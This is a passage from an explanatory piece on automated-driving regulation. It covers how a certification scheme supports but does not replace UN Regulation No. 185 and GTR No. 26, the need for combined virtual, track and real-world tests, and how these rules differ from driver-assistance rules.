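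According to Highways News, the scheme can support evidence for UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Highways News described that regulation and the related Global Technical Regulation No. 26 as recently adopted. Both require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to show that the test environments are credible, so the simulated runs in the invented case would not be enough on their own.

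Even after adoption, a UN Regulation binds only the countries that have agreed to apply it, and a Global Technical Regulation must first pass into national law. A developer therefore needs to check the date and legal position in each market. These rules cover systems that do all the driving while switched on. A following controller that leaves a human driver in charge, as in the 100-car test, is driver assistance and comes under other rules.
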